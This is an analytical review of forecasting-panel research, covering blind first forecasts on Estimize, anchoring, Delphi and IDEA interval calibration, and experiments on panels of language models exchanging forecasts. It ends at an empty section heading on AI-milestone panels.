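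People may be more likely to look at the page when they know little, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the site in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, randomly chosen users saw a version of the page that hid other users' forecasts and their average but still showed the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. The researchers matched each of these blind forecasts with one made within 24 hours of it by a user who saw the full page.

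The blind forecasts were individually slightly less accurate, but their average was more accurate than the matched forecasts' average for 62 of 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001, which seems far too low. A simple sign test on 62 of 103 gives about 0.02, so the result is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

After submitting a blind forecast, users saw the full page and could revise. In the 104 cases the researchers analysed, the revision closed about half the gap to the group's average. Da and Huang report that in a pilot covering 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the revised average for ten companies and significantly less accurate for two, with one tie. Nine of the ten differences in favour of the blind average were half a cent per share or less. Adding up the errors in their results shows that the differences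 in each direction total about 3.2 cents, so the mean error over all 13 companies was 22.9 cents both before and after revision. (A sum in cents gives more weight to companies with high earnings per share.) Once people had committed to a blind forecast, letting them see the others' numbers and revise made little difference to the accuracy of the group's average.

In November 2015, Estimize switched all users to a page that initially hid other users' forecasts. For the same 1,641 companies, Estimize's average forecast beat the Wall Street average 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% of the time in the year after the switch. No group of users kept the old page for comparison, so other changes to the site or its users may have contributed to the improvement.

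Some users had more influence than others. Da and Huang ranked users by how often others looked at their forecasts, directly or through a chain of views, much as Google ranks web pages. When the page included forecasts from many highly ranked users, people who looked at it gave even less weight to their own information. If influential users raised their forecasts while the company's share price was falling, which suggests a mistake, the final average became less accurate. Da and Huang report that influential users were no more accurate than others, though they assume the opposite in one passage.

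A forecasting panel differs from Estimize in ways that could change the size of the effect. Estimize users competed for points, did not have to give reasons, and learned the answer within weeks. The experiment is still valuable because it concerned real events, included many people who knew the field, and randomized who saw the others' numbers.

### Numbers from the organiser

An organiser can anchor a panel without meaning to by putting a number in the question. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) used five studies with 6,981 participants to examine why people do this when they ask for advice, and what effect it has. OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal that published the work, gives the example of asking how long a project will take and then adding "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" People who included a number gained less from averaging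 the replies, because the replies shared a source of error.

A little algebra explains the loss. Suppose that a supplied number *A* pulls each member's estimate a fraction *a* of the way towards it. The panel's mean then becomes

(1 − *a*) *x̄* + *aA*

The size of the panel does not appear in this formula. If the form for test X suggests 2050 and the pull is 20%, the five specialists' mean moves from 2033 to 2036.4, and a panel of 500 people with the same mean would move just as far. A colleague who speaks second anchors three people in a group of five, while a number printed on the form anchors everyone. (The wording of survey questions on AI can have a similar effect.)

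A slider's end points can influence a forecast, as can its starting position. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, ran seven studies with 5,279 participants who adjusted from a starting value. People were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was close to the largest adjustment the form allowed, even though the limit was plainly irrelevant. They seem to avoid adjustments that look extreme. If a slider starts at 2035, a specialist's move to 2043 looks more extreme when the slider ends at 2045 than when it ends at 2100.

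Real-time Delphi combines these problems. Theodore Gordon, who co-wrote RAND's 1964 technology forecasts, and Adam Pease described this online version of the method in 2006. It has no rounds. Members log in whenever they like over days or weeks, answer, and see the group's current median and interquartile range along with the reasons others have given. They can change their answers as often as they want, and the displayed figures update as others revise theirs. Some platforms draw the group's answers as a chart directly over the answer slider.

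In the usual design, members see the group's figures only after they have answered, so their first answers are independent. If the software shows the running median earlier, the first members to answer can anchor the rest, as the first speakers in a meeting can. Suppose the specialists who estimate 2045 and 2033 answer first. The third member, who would have said 2030, then sees a median of 2039 that looks like the panel's view but comes from two people. If the organiser fills the empty screen with a starting value of their own, members see a number that no panel member gave.

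Many platforms also flag an answer that lies outside the interquartile range and ask the member to justify it. A busy member can avoid the extra work by moving inside the range, so the request may encourage agreement. Heiko von der Gracht and colleagues have found that real-time and round-based Delphi give comparable results. That is reassuring about the change of format, but it doesn't show that either format is accurate. Before November 2015, Estimize worked much like a real-time Delphi that displays the running average too early, so its experiment is the better guide to when the average should be shown.

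Seeing a number first isn't always harmful. Estimize deliberately left the Wall Street average on the blind page to give users with no information of their own a reasonable starting point. Rader and colleagues found that people who saw advice first still did better than people who saw none. A panel on test X could sensibly receive the current best score and its history, because these help panelists estimate the date without showing them someone else's forecast of it.

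### Remedies

Hiding the group's figures until a member has answered has the best support. The Estimize experiment tested it on real forecasts, and Rader and colleagues' results also support it. It is easy to implement, because the software only has to hide the median until the member saves an estimate. An empty box for the year is safer than a slider with a preset value. This advice follows from the work on starting values and ranges, although Lewis and colleagues studied how far people adjust, not how a panel performs.

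Anonymity reduces copying, but less than writing down a judgement first. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, it reduced copied errors from 7.08 to 5.92 among students who had written nothing, a much smaller drop than a written judgement produced. Many of the students had not understood that they were anonymous, so the full effect may be larger. Even perfect anonymity would not reduce informational influence, because people can find an estimate persuasive without knowing who made it. In the Zurich experiment, students' estimates converged even though the figures they saw had no names attached.

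Revealing all the estimates at once removes the advantage of speaking first, if members have already settled on their numbers. The case for it rests on common practice and on the arithmetic of how early estimates influence later ones when members speak in turn. None of the experiments described here compares a simultaneous reveal with having members read out their written estimates one by one, and the two should produce the same list if members read faithfully. A simultaneous reveal mainly prevents a member from quietly changing 2030 to 2034 after hearing a colleague say 2045. It doesn't stop the estimates from influencing members once everyone has seen them.

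The IDEA protocol and the nominal group technique both ask for private final answers. The reasoning is sound, since members can admit to changing their minds without losing face and don't have to pretend they did if they didn't. There is little direct evidence, however. In *Two to tango*, partners agreed on a joint answer and then each gave a final individual estimate. Those who had talked were still more accurate than before the conversation, while those who had only exchanged bids fell back to about their earlier level. People evidently keep what they learned from discussion when they answer individually again. The experiment did not compare private final answers with public ones, so the choice between them is still based on practice.

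Other remedies try to reduce members' attachment to their own estimates. In their fourth study, Minson and colleagues found that partners moved further towards each other and became more accurate when they asked about the basis of the other's estimate than when they explained their own. A facilitator can therefore have the specialist who forecast 2030 question the one who forecast 2045, rather than have each defend a date. In separate experiments, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked some participants to revise their estimates from another judge's perspective. These participants relied less on their first estimates, weighted the available opinions more equally and gave more accurate answers.

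Both techniques improve individual estimates, but they could make the panel's average worse if its most accurate members are also the most stubborn. They make the most sense when the discussion has produced evidence that should change every member's estimate.

An organiser can also keep the first estimates on file and give members a blank form for the second round, so that they estimate afresh instead of adjusting an old number. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who wrote their first judgements on an erasable pad stuck to them less than students who signed a sheet, which gives some reason to expect a blank form to work. It is still a guess that this would apply to forecasting panels, but an organiser could test it by showing half the members their old numbers.

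## What happens to the width and calibration of intervals?

Discussion can improve a panel's best estimate while making its interval worse. The width of an interval depends on how wrong members think they could be, and people tend to feel surer when they hear others agree, even if the others knew nothing new.

Suppose that each of the five specialists typically misses dates like that of test X by five years (the standard deviation of their errors). If their errors were independent and followed a bell curve around zero, the error of their mean would have a standard deviation of 5/√5, or 2.2 years. An 80% interval would then extend 2.9 years either side of the mean. But specialists read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so their errors are probably correlated. If any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

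σ² × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of one member's error and *n* is the number of members. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the mean's error is 4.1 years, and the interval has to extend 5.3 years either side. A panel that treats its agreement as five independent confirmations will stop at 2.9 years, and its "80%" interval will contain the truth only about 51% of the time. Schultze and colleagues' pairs made a similar mistake when they discounted advice as if their own two opinions were independent.

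### Coverage and the interval score

Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the truth, and it takes many questions to measure. A perfectly calibrated panel that gives 80% intervals for 13 unrelated questions will capture nine or fewer of the answers about a quarter of the time.

Coverage also ignores width. A forecaster could reach exactly 80% by giving eight absurdly wide intervals and two that are certain to miss. The interval score prevents this by charging for both width and misses. For an 80% interval from *L* to *U* and a true value *T*, the score is

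(*U* − *L*) + 10 × (the distance by which *T* falls outside the interval)

A lower score is better, and the score includes no penalty when the true date falls inside the interval. Suppose a system first passes test X at 2026.7 (September 2026), and a panel could have given any of three intervals.

| Interval | Width in years | Distance missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: 2027–2035 | 8 | 0.3 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
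| Narrowed by discussion: 2029–2033 | 4 | 2.3 | 4 + 23 = 27 |
| Widened by discussion: 2026–2036 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

All three intervals have the same midpoint, 2031, so comparing central estimates would show no difference between them. The score can also get worse while the central estimate improves. If the panel moved from 2026–2036 to 2028–2031, the midpoint would be 1.5 years closer to the truth, but the score would rise from 10 to 16.

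The penalty multiplier is ten because the intervals are set at the 80% level. Moving the lower bound one month earlier always adds a month to the width, and it reduces the penalty by ten months if the true date is at least a month before the old bound. The move lowers the expected score only if the chance of this is more than one in ten. A forecaster who wants the lowest expected score therefore leaves a 10% chance below the interval and 10% above it, so they believe the interval has an 80% chance of containing the true date. The multiplier would be 4 for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% interval.

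One outcome can't show which panel judged its uncertainty well. If a system had passed in 2031, the narrowest interval would have scored 4, better than the other two. An organiser needs to average the scores over many questions, after putting them on a comparable scale if some forecasts are in years and others in percentages.

### The four-question format

People's intervals are usually too narrow, which psychologists call overprecision. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the industry and the university, and found experts about as overconfident as novices. The experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which alone would have raised their coverage, so their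 intervals were presumably narrower too. A panel that learns from discussion could likewise end up with a better central estimate and too much confidence in it.

IDEA is designed to reduce overprecision through the way it asks for estimates. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked scientists for estimates using a version in which each member answers four questions in order. For test X, a specialist might answer as follows.

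1. What is the lowest the value could realistically be? (2028)
2. What is the highest? (2036)
3. What is your best guess? (2030)
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your interval contains the truth? (60%)

Another specialist may be 95% confident in their interval, so the facilitator can't compare the two directly. The facilitator therefore rescales every interval to a common level, usually 80%. If *B* is the best guess, *C* the member's stated confidence and *S* the common level, the method that Hemming and colleagues used gives

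new lower bound = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

new upper bound = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Here *S*/*C* is 80/60, so the interval of 2028–2036 becomes 2027.3–2038. If a bound becomes impossible, such as a past date for something that hasn't happened, the facilitator moves it to the nearest possible value.

Linear rescaling is crude. Under a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% requires an interval 1.52 times as wide, but the formula makes it only 1.33 times as wide. For very confident members, the formula leaves intervals too wide. Burgman and colleagues assumed a bell curve or another shape, depending on the question, and found that the choice made little difference to the picture that members saw. The choice of shape could matter more for coverage, since a miss may be due to the formula instead of the member. Hemming and colleagues therefore show members their rescaled intervals and ask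 them to correct any that don't match their beliefs.

Even if the facilitator later changes the confidence level, the fourth question lets people choose a range first and judge it afterwards, which they seem to do better than producing a range for a confidence level that someone else has set. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the format in three studies with 21, 24 and 34 specialists, who estimated rates of infectious disease or the size of marine invertebrate populations. The specialists' 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time. In the two relevant studies, the four-question format reduced overconfidence more than a three-question format with a set confidence level. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be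 very small.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues also describe their 68.1% as a substantial improvement on earlier studies. Some of that improvement may come from asking for 80% intervals, since many older experiments asked for 90%. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Budescu and Du in which people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were too wide. In the paper's own three experiments, 550 people recruited online answered the four questions about percentages. Their intervals, rescaled to 80%, contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time. The format therefore probably helps, but the intervals are still too narrow.

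Widening everyone's intervals by a fixed percentage may not calibrate them reliably. If errors follow a bell curve, intervals with 68% coverage would need to be about 29% wider to reach 80%. A contributor to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), an online discussion of this problem, doubts that any mathematical correction would work consistently and thinks psychological techniques might help a lot. In the reef study by Hemming and colleagues, men's 80% intervals contained the truth 61% of the time before discussion and women's 81%, so a correction that suited the men would have made the women's intervals too wide.

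### Before and after discussion in the IDEA studies

Best estimates generally became more accurate after discussion in the IDEA studies, but there is less evidence on intervals. Burgman and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, in which 123 specialists in health, ecology and related fields answered five to ten factual questions each. The average accuracy of their best guesses improved after discussion in all six. The specialists also gave intervals, but the published results cover only the best guesses. In two workshops, half the participants saw the others' estimates but didn't discuss them before answering again. This could have helped separate the effect of seeing others' estimates from the effect of discussing them, but Burgman and colleagues report only that excluding these participants made no important difference.

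More evidence comes from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, in which another team used IDEA. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) report that the method predicted geopolitical events well. A further analysis by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, examines the intervals, covering 150 participants and 155 questions, such as whether the Turkish government would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. For each event, participants gave a lowest, a highest and a best probability.

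After discussion, most participants had better Brier scores and narrower intervals. Nobody can say whether the narrower intervals were better calibrated, because an event either happens or doesn't, so an interval such as 60% to 80% never contains the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Hanea and colleagues say they ask for such bounds mainly to make people think harder about the best estimate. An organiser who wants intervals that can be checked against what happens with an AI milestone should therefore ask for a range of dates or benchmark scores instead of a range around a probability.

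The participants who contributed most to the discussion, by commenting or by adding and viewing sources, had better Brier scores, though they may have been better forecasters to begin with. Their activity had no clear relationship with the width of their intervals, so Hanea and colleagues speculate that people became more confident because they saw other members' intervals, rather than because they talked. If so, the revealing step narrows the intervals. Testing this would require an experiment, because every participant in the tournament both saw the intervals and could talk.

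The extra confidence matters because narrower intervals did not reliably go with better Brier scores or better calibration among participants who had answered at least 20 questions. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, which also uses geopolitical forecasts, describes the loss of independence between members' judgements after discussion as relatively modest and finds that better group accuracy made up for it. But that finding concerns the probabilities, and members can keep different best estimates while all becoming too sure of them.

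Hemming and colleagues measured coverage for 58 participants in eight groups, who gave intervals for future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish. Thirteen of the questions could be checked. The groups' median coverage rose from 69% before discussion to 77% afterwards, while the median width stayed at about a fifth of the full range of answers. Their best estimates also became slightly more accurate. Discussion therefore improved calibration without widening the intervals, perhaps because members moved their intervals closer to the true values. Members changed their intervals on a median of seven questions and their best estimates on only three.

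With 13 questions, though, going from 69% to 77% means capturing ten answers instead of nine. Four groups captured one more answer after discussion, one captured one fewer, and three stayed the same. Because all eight groups answered the same questions, one easy or surprising question could have affected several of them at once. The gain also depends on leaving out the 18 people who withdrew after the first round. When Hemming and colleagues included these people's first estimates in the final averages, the groups captured one fewer answer. Neither this study nor the tournament had a control group that revised its answers without feedback or discussion.

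### Why groups can be more accurate and just as overconfident

In 1989, Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry asked people, working alone and in groups of three, for 99% intervals around the number of US deaths from each of 15 causes. According to *Group decision making*, a set of course notes, the groups were more accurate but gave narrower intervals, so they were about as overprecise as individuals. Nearly everyone (98%) believed their group's judgements were in the more accurate half.

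Suppose discussion cuts a panel's typical error from five years to four, and the panel narrows its interval by the same 20%. Its coverage stays the same, and if that was 50%, the panel is still badly overconfident. If the panel kept the interval at its old width, the smaller errors would raise its coverage. Narrowing the interval is justified only if it was wide enough to begin with, and people's intervals seldom are.

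Discussion can also make people less certain. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* compares experts' answers before and after group discussion of threats to bays in New Zealand. The experts had to identify the main causes of harm before estimating the risk. Their answers became more consistent, but they were less sure of them. Becoming less sure is sensible if a discussion turns up causes that some members hadn't considered. A panel on test X might also become less sure if it learned that the test's organisers could change the rules, and its members could then give intervals that are similar but wide.

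Forecasters can work in teams without becoming overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those forecasters answered many questions over three years and gave probabilities for events with clear outcomes, so their results may be weak evidence about a panel that meets once to give a range of dates.

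### Combining members' intervals

After the last round, the organiser has to combine several intervals into one, and the method can matter as much as the discussion. Suppose two specialists' 80% intervals for test X are 2027–2031 and 2037–2041, and each represents a bell curve around its midpoint.

| Method | Combined 80% interval | Width in years | Score if a system passes in 2030 | Score if a system passes in 2034 |
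|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the endpoints | 2032–2036 | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Average the distributions | 2027.7–2040.3 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Take the lowest and highest bounds | 2027–2041 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

To average the endpoints, the organiser takes the mean of the lower bounds and the mean of the upper bounds. The resulting interval is only as wide as the members' average interval, however much they disagree. In this example, it excludes both specialists' best estimates, 2029 and 2039. Taking the median of each set of endpoints reduces the influence of an extreme member but has the same weakness.

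To average the distributions, the organiser takes each year and averages the probabilities that members give to a pass by then. The combined interval runs from the date when this average reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%. Disagreement widens the interval, which helps if each member is overconfident. If the truth lies between two members who disagree, the extra width is unnecessary, as the last column shows. The third method, called enveloping, usually gives the widest interval, and one member's extreme bound can make it useless.

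Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, applied four methods of combining intervals to data from two earlier studies: averaging the endpoints, taking their medians, enveloping, and averaging probabilities. They found that combined intervals can reduce the overconfidence typical of individuals. In the reef study, however, Hemming and colleagues averaged the endpoints, and before discussion the groups' intervals had the same 69% coverage as individuals' intervals, although the groups' best estimates were more accurate. Coverage was still 69% when they averaged the intervals of all 58 participants, both before and after discussion.

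In work on AI risk, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's answers and sample from these distributions, which can preserve disagreement that averaging the endpoints of the experts' intervals would hide.

The organiser could also ask the group to combine its members' intervals into one. Scott Plous compared the two approaches in 1995 and found that pooling intervals from people who had worked separately reduced overconfidence more than having them interact. Pooling may have an advantage partly because an interval that keeps everyone's extremes is wider and so contains the truth more often. The interval score is a fairer test than coverage alone because it penalises that extra width.

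Another option is to give more weight to members who have done well on earlier questions. Roger Cooke's Classical Model does this by testing experts on questions with known answers and rewarding intervals that are well calibrated and narrow. Hanea and colleagues cite a review in which weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 54 of 73 professional panels. In their own tournament data, performance weighting brought a slight improvement that was not statistically significant.

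No method of combining intervals can restore a disagreement that discussion has removed. If both specialists settle on 2032–2036, every method in the table gives 2032–2036, whether the specialists learned something or just compromised. If the organiser has kept the first intervals, a reader can see that the panel began ten years apart and ask what new evidence justified the change.

### Does writing an estimate first change the interval?

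None of these studies both varied whether members wrote an initial estimate before discussion and measured their intervals. Mandel and colleagues came closest, but they studied individuals and varied when each person gave a best estimate. Half gave it before setting an interval, and half gave it after setting an interval and rating their confidence in it. IDEA's designers chose the second order partly because they expected people who start with a best estimate to stay too close to it and give a narrow interval.

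Intervals were about as wide when people gave their best estimate first as when they gave it last. In the first experiment, for example, they averaged 42.0 percentage points with the best estimate first and 42.7 with it last. Confidence and coverage did not differ significantly in any of the three experiments. Best estimates were slightly more accurate when people set the interval first, by 0.29 standard deviations across the experiments, but most of the individual comparisons were not significant. Earlier studies disagreed about calibration. Block and Harper found in 1991 that writing a best estimate first reduced overprecision, while Soll and Klayman found in 2004 that the order made no difference.

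These results are some evidence that writing down a first estimate doesn't narrow a member's own interval. But everyone in the experiments by Mandel and colleagues gave a best estimate at some point, nobody saw anyone else's, and the questions had answers between 0% and 100%. A member who has written 2030 may narrow their interval after seeing that four colleagues wrote something similar.

An experiment on panels would need two sets of groups with the same questions and the same discussion. Members of one set would write down a best estimate and an interval before the discussion, and members of the other would not. Everyone would then give a final interval in private, and the researchers would compare coverage and interval scores once the answers were known. A third set, whose members see each other's best estimates but not their intervals, would test whether seeing the intervals is what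 makes people more confident. Until someone runs this experiment, an organiser can publish panels' first intervals if their final ones keep scoring worse.

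## Do panels of language models gain from exchanging first forecasts?

Panels of different language models seem to forecast slightly better after their members exchange first forecasts and reasons. Panels of identical copies generally don't, unless each copy has different evidence. (A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and writes replies to instructions, called prompts.)

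Panels of language models allow comparisons that are hard to make with people, who can't forget a discussion and then forecast the same event again without it. In these experiments, a model's forecast draws only on its training and the prompt, so researchers can put the same question to the same panel with and without an exchange of forecasts. They can also fill a panel with copies of one model. If they ask about an event that happened after the models' training data ended, they can score the forecasts immediately, and the models can't have memorised the outcome.

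### Three models read one another's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One question was whether new US claims for unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in one week of June 2025. Three models first gave separate probabilities with reasons. Each then received the other two models' forecasts and reasons and could revise its own forecast. The panel's forecast, both before and after the exchange, was the median of the three.

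Some panels had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. The researchers prepared three pieces of background information for each question. They either gave all three to every member or gave each member a different one.

The forecasts were scored by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

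| Panel | Information | Log loss before exchange | Log loss after exchange | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three copies of one model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Mixed panels improved by about 0.02 whether or not their members had the same information. With shared information, this is like raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The result is small and also fragile, because a simple correction for running four tests raises the p-value from 0.017 to about 0.07. Calibration did not clearly change.

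Panels of copies did slightly worse after the exchange, but not significantly so. Nearly all of the decline came from the Gemini panels.

The background information didn't improve even the first forecasts, so the experiment couldn't show whether panels gain by pooling what their members know. It also had no condition in which models reconsidered without seeing other forecasts. The panels of copies partly make up for this, because they received the same request to reconsider and did not improve. Reconsidering alone therefore probably doesn't explain the mixed panels' gain. Different models may have caught different mistakes, or the weakest model may just have moved its forecasts towards those of the better ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the experiment did not directly measure whether the models' errors differed.

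### Copies with different evidence

Copies of one model can benefit from an exchange if they have different information to share. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of a small OpenAI model 375 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Each copy received the documents most relevant to the question, plus some that the others didn't have.

The panel's Brier score was 0.206 without any exchange, 0.211 when the copies exchanged only numbers, and 0.178 when they read one another's forecasts and reasons. This fits the evidence from human groups that sharing reasons as well as numbers helps, plausibly because members can't learn what was in a document from a probability alone. A further exchange worsened the score from 0.178 to 0.196, which Li and colleagues attribute to members converging on a consensus once they had shared most of what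 they knew.

However, the 0.178 was probably a lucky run. Over three runs, the same model averaged 0.208 without exchange and 0.189 with it. The benefit of exchanging reasons still appears in these averages, but the apparent harm from a further exchange may be due to chance.

An organiser shouldn't withhold evidence from members just to make them differ. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites a test of 15 models on hidden profiles, tasks in which only the combined facts point to the right option. Groups whose members each held some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single model with all the facts.

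### Talking compared with seeing the answers

The laboratory that ran the Argentine chat experiments has since tried a similar procedure with language models. In Study 1 of *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar in each of 14 photographs. The jar held between 38 and 589 disks, and a one-euro coin beside it showed the scale.

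Each model first estimated alone. Groups of three then discussed the photograph in short messages, averaging about seven words, for up to ten rounds, and tried to agree on a number. During the discussion, a model saw another's first estimate only if the other model mentioned it. In a separate condition, each model saw the other two estimates and revised its own without discussion.

Seeing the estimates reduced the error, and discussion reduced it further. The average of a group's first estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the number the group agreed on was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The extra looks at the photograph that the models got during discussion probably don't explain this gain, because groups of three copies of the same model got them too and did no better than the average of their first estimates.

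Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues report some p-values with more than 80 zeros after the decimal point. These are much less impressive than they look because, as the researchers explain, running the models more times can shrink such a p-value. The study used only 14 photographs, and extra runs don't increase that number.

### Forecasting the World Cup

In Study 4, the same three models forecast the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 men's football World Cup. The models had no access to news, and their training data ended before the draw that decided the groups. For each of the 44 events, the researchers compared the models' probabilities for Polymarket's favourite with Polymarket's own.

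The average Brier score, calculated from the published figures for each event, fell from 0.184 for the separate forecasts to 0.176 after discussion. Discussion improved the forecast for 31 of the 44 events (p = 0.0016). The market scored 0.165. The researchers conclude that the models matched the market after discussion, but 44 events are too few to rule out a modest gap.

The gain from discussion may be due less to good reasoning than to how often the favourites won. Discussion raised the favourite's average probability from 62.9% to 64.0%, and the favourites won 35 of the 44 events (80%), while market prices implied only about 30 wins. Adding 1.1 percentage points to every separate forecast, with no discussion, would have produced nearly half of the improvement.

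About 70% of the improvement came from the 12 questions about group winners. For these, each model first divided 100% among the teams in a group, but after discussion the three models had to name one winner and agree on its probability. Having to name a winner may by itself have raised the probability. The average forecast for the favourite rose in all 12 groups, and 11 of those favourites won. For the knockout matches, where the two kinds of answer are equivalent, the average Brier score improved by only 0.003.

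Working alone, Google's model was more accurate than the groups were after discussion, both here and on the jar task. But an organiser couldn't have known in advance to choose it, because Anthropic's model was the best of the three at judging scientific papers. A mixed panel gives some protection against choosing the wrong model, even if discussion adds little.

### Simulated expert panels

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play every part in a Delphi study. Five copies of one model received different roles, such as malware engineer or threat analyst, and another copy acted as the facilitator.

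The researchers tested the simulated experts by having them estimate how often various AI systems succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, where the true rates were known. They hid one system's rate at a time and gave the panel the remaining rates and descriptions of the systems. With the two most advanced models they used, the panel's average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points from averaging the other systems' rates. On one set of tasks, the largest miss came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the tasks.

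These checks used a single round, so they don't show whether feedback helps. Lorenz and Fritz ran the second round only for comparisons with earlier human panels, on AI-assisted cybercrime and melting ice sheets, where nobody knows the right answers. On one set of cybercrime questions, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by an average of 5.0 points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The models' median estimates of how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under high warming were about half the human median. Agreement with people is reassuring, but it would also occur if the models repeated people's mistakes.

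The second round did show how feedback can mislead. One question asked for the average ransom that victims of an attack would pay. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid an average of $550,000. The question was meant to cover only victims who paid, and the human experts read it that way. Four of the five simulated experts on the Claude Opus 4.1 panel instead multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and estimated $575,000. The facilitator's summary gave a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert was notably higher. The fifth expert then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom."

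One member of the GPT-5.1 panel was in the same position and kept its estimate, noting that the others had probably understood the question differently. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert on both panels gave a first estimate close to $550,000. A facilitator could have found the problem without a new study by asking the outlier how it had read the question.

Giving copies of one model different roles created little lasting disagreement. In the ransomware study, the copies differed by an average of 2.4 points in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback. Two different models playing the same role, on panels that never saw each other's answers, differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, rather than by the final spread.

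### From models to people

The results support two ideas from the human experiments: members need to know or notice different things for an exchange to help, and their reasons can contain information that their numerical forecasts don't. The results are a poor guide to how much a human panel would gain.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so even models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues cite research that found correlated errors at rates above 60%. Human specialists also read the same papers, but they have had different careers and may know things that nobody has published. Exchanging first forecasts could therefore help specialists more than it helps models.

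Models also have no reputation to protect, and a copy playing a malware engineer doesn't depend on another copy for promotion. Experiments with models therefore leave out some of the pressures that anonymity and private revision are supposed to reduce. The ransom example shows that a model can still give in to a majority, but not how often a junior researcher would give in to a director.

The prompt can also encourage revision. Schneider and Schramm asked each model what evidence it had missed and whether it should update, though they added that it need not. The World Cup models were told to try to reach a consensus. According to *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, the results of debates between models depend on how strongly the prompt pushes the models to agree. Even telling models they are in a group might matter. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past events for models to forecast,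 members of a group appeared more accurate than lone forecasters before seeing one another's forecasts. The researchers suggest that being told about competitors may have helped, but describe the evidence as anecdotal.

People and models can respond differently to the same procedure. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, but that most of the models they tested showed no comparable gain.

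### No experiment leaves out the first forecast

In all the exchange experiments described here, the models make a first forecast before any contact, so the experiments can't show whether making one helps. The jar and World Cup studies hide first answers from the other members, but each model can still see its own throughout the discussion.

A model might hold an initial opinion even if it doesn't write down a forecast. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had groups of three copies of the same model diagnose diseases from symptoms in 90 runs. Copies of Llama 3.1 often became more confident in the right diagnosis than any of them had been at the start, which can't happen if members only average one another's answers, as in the DeGroot model. Pokharel and Dantu attribute this to an internal belief that keeps pulling each copy's answers towards it,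 whatever the other copies say. Copies of gpt-oss came much closer to simple averaging, so not all models show this pull.

Researchers could run the missing comparison by giving the same models the same questions with and without a first forecast. They could also add a condition in which the models forecast twice with no discussion. These tests should be cheap, since Li and colleagues put the cost of running their panel on all 375 questions at about $12.

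## What have panels on AI milestones done with first estimates, and how did they fare?

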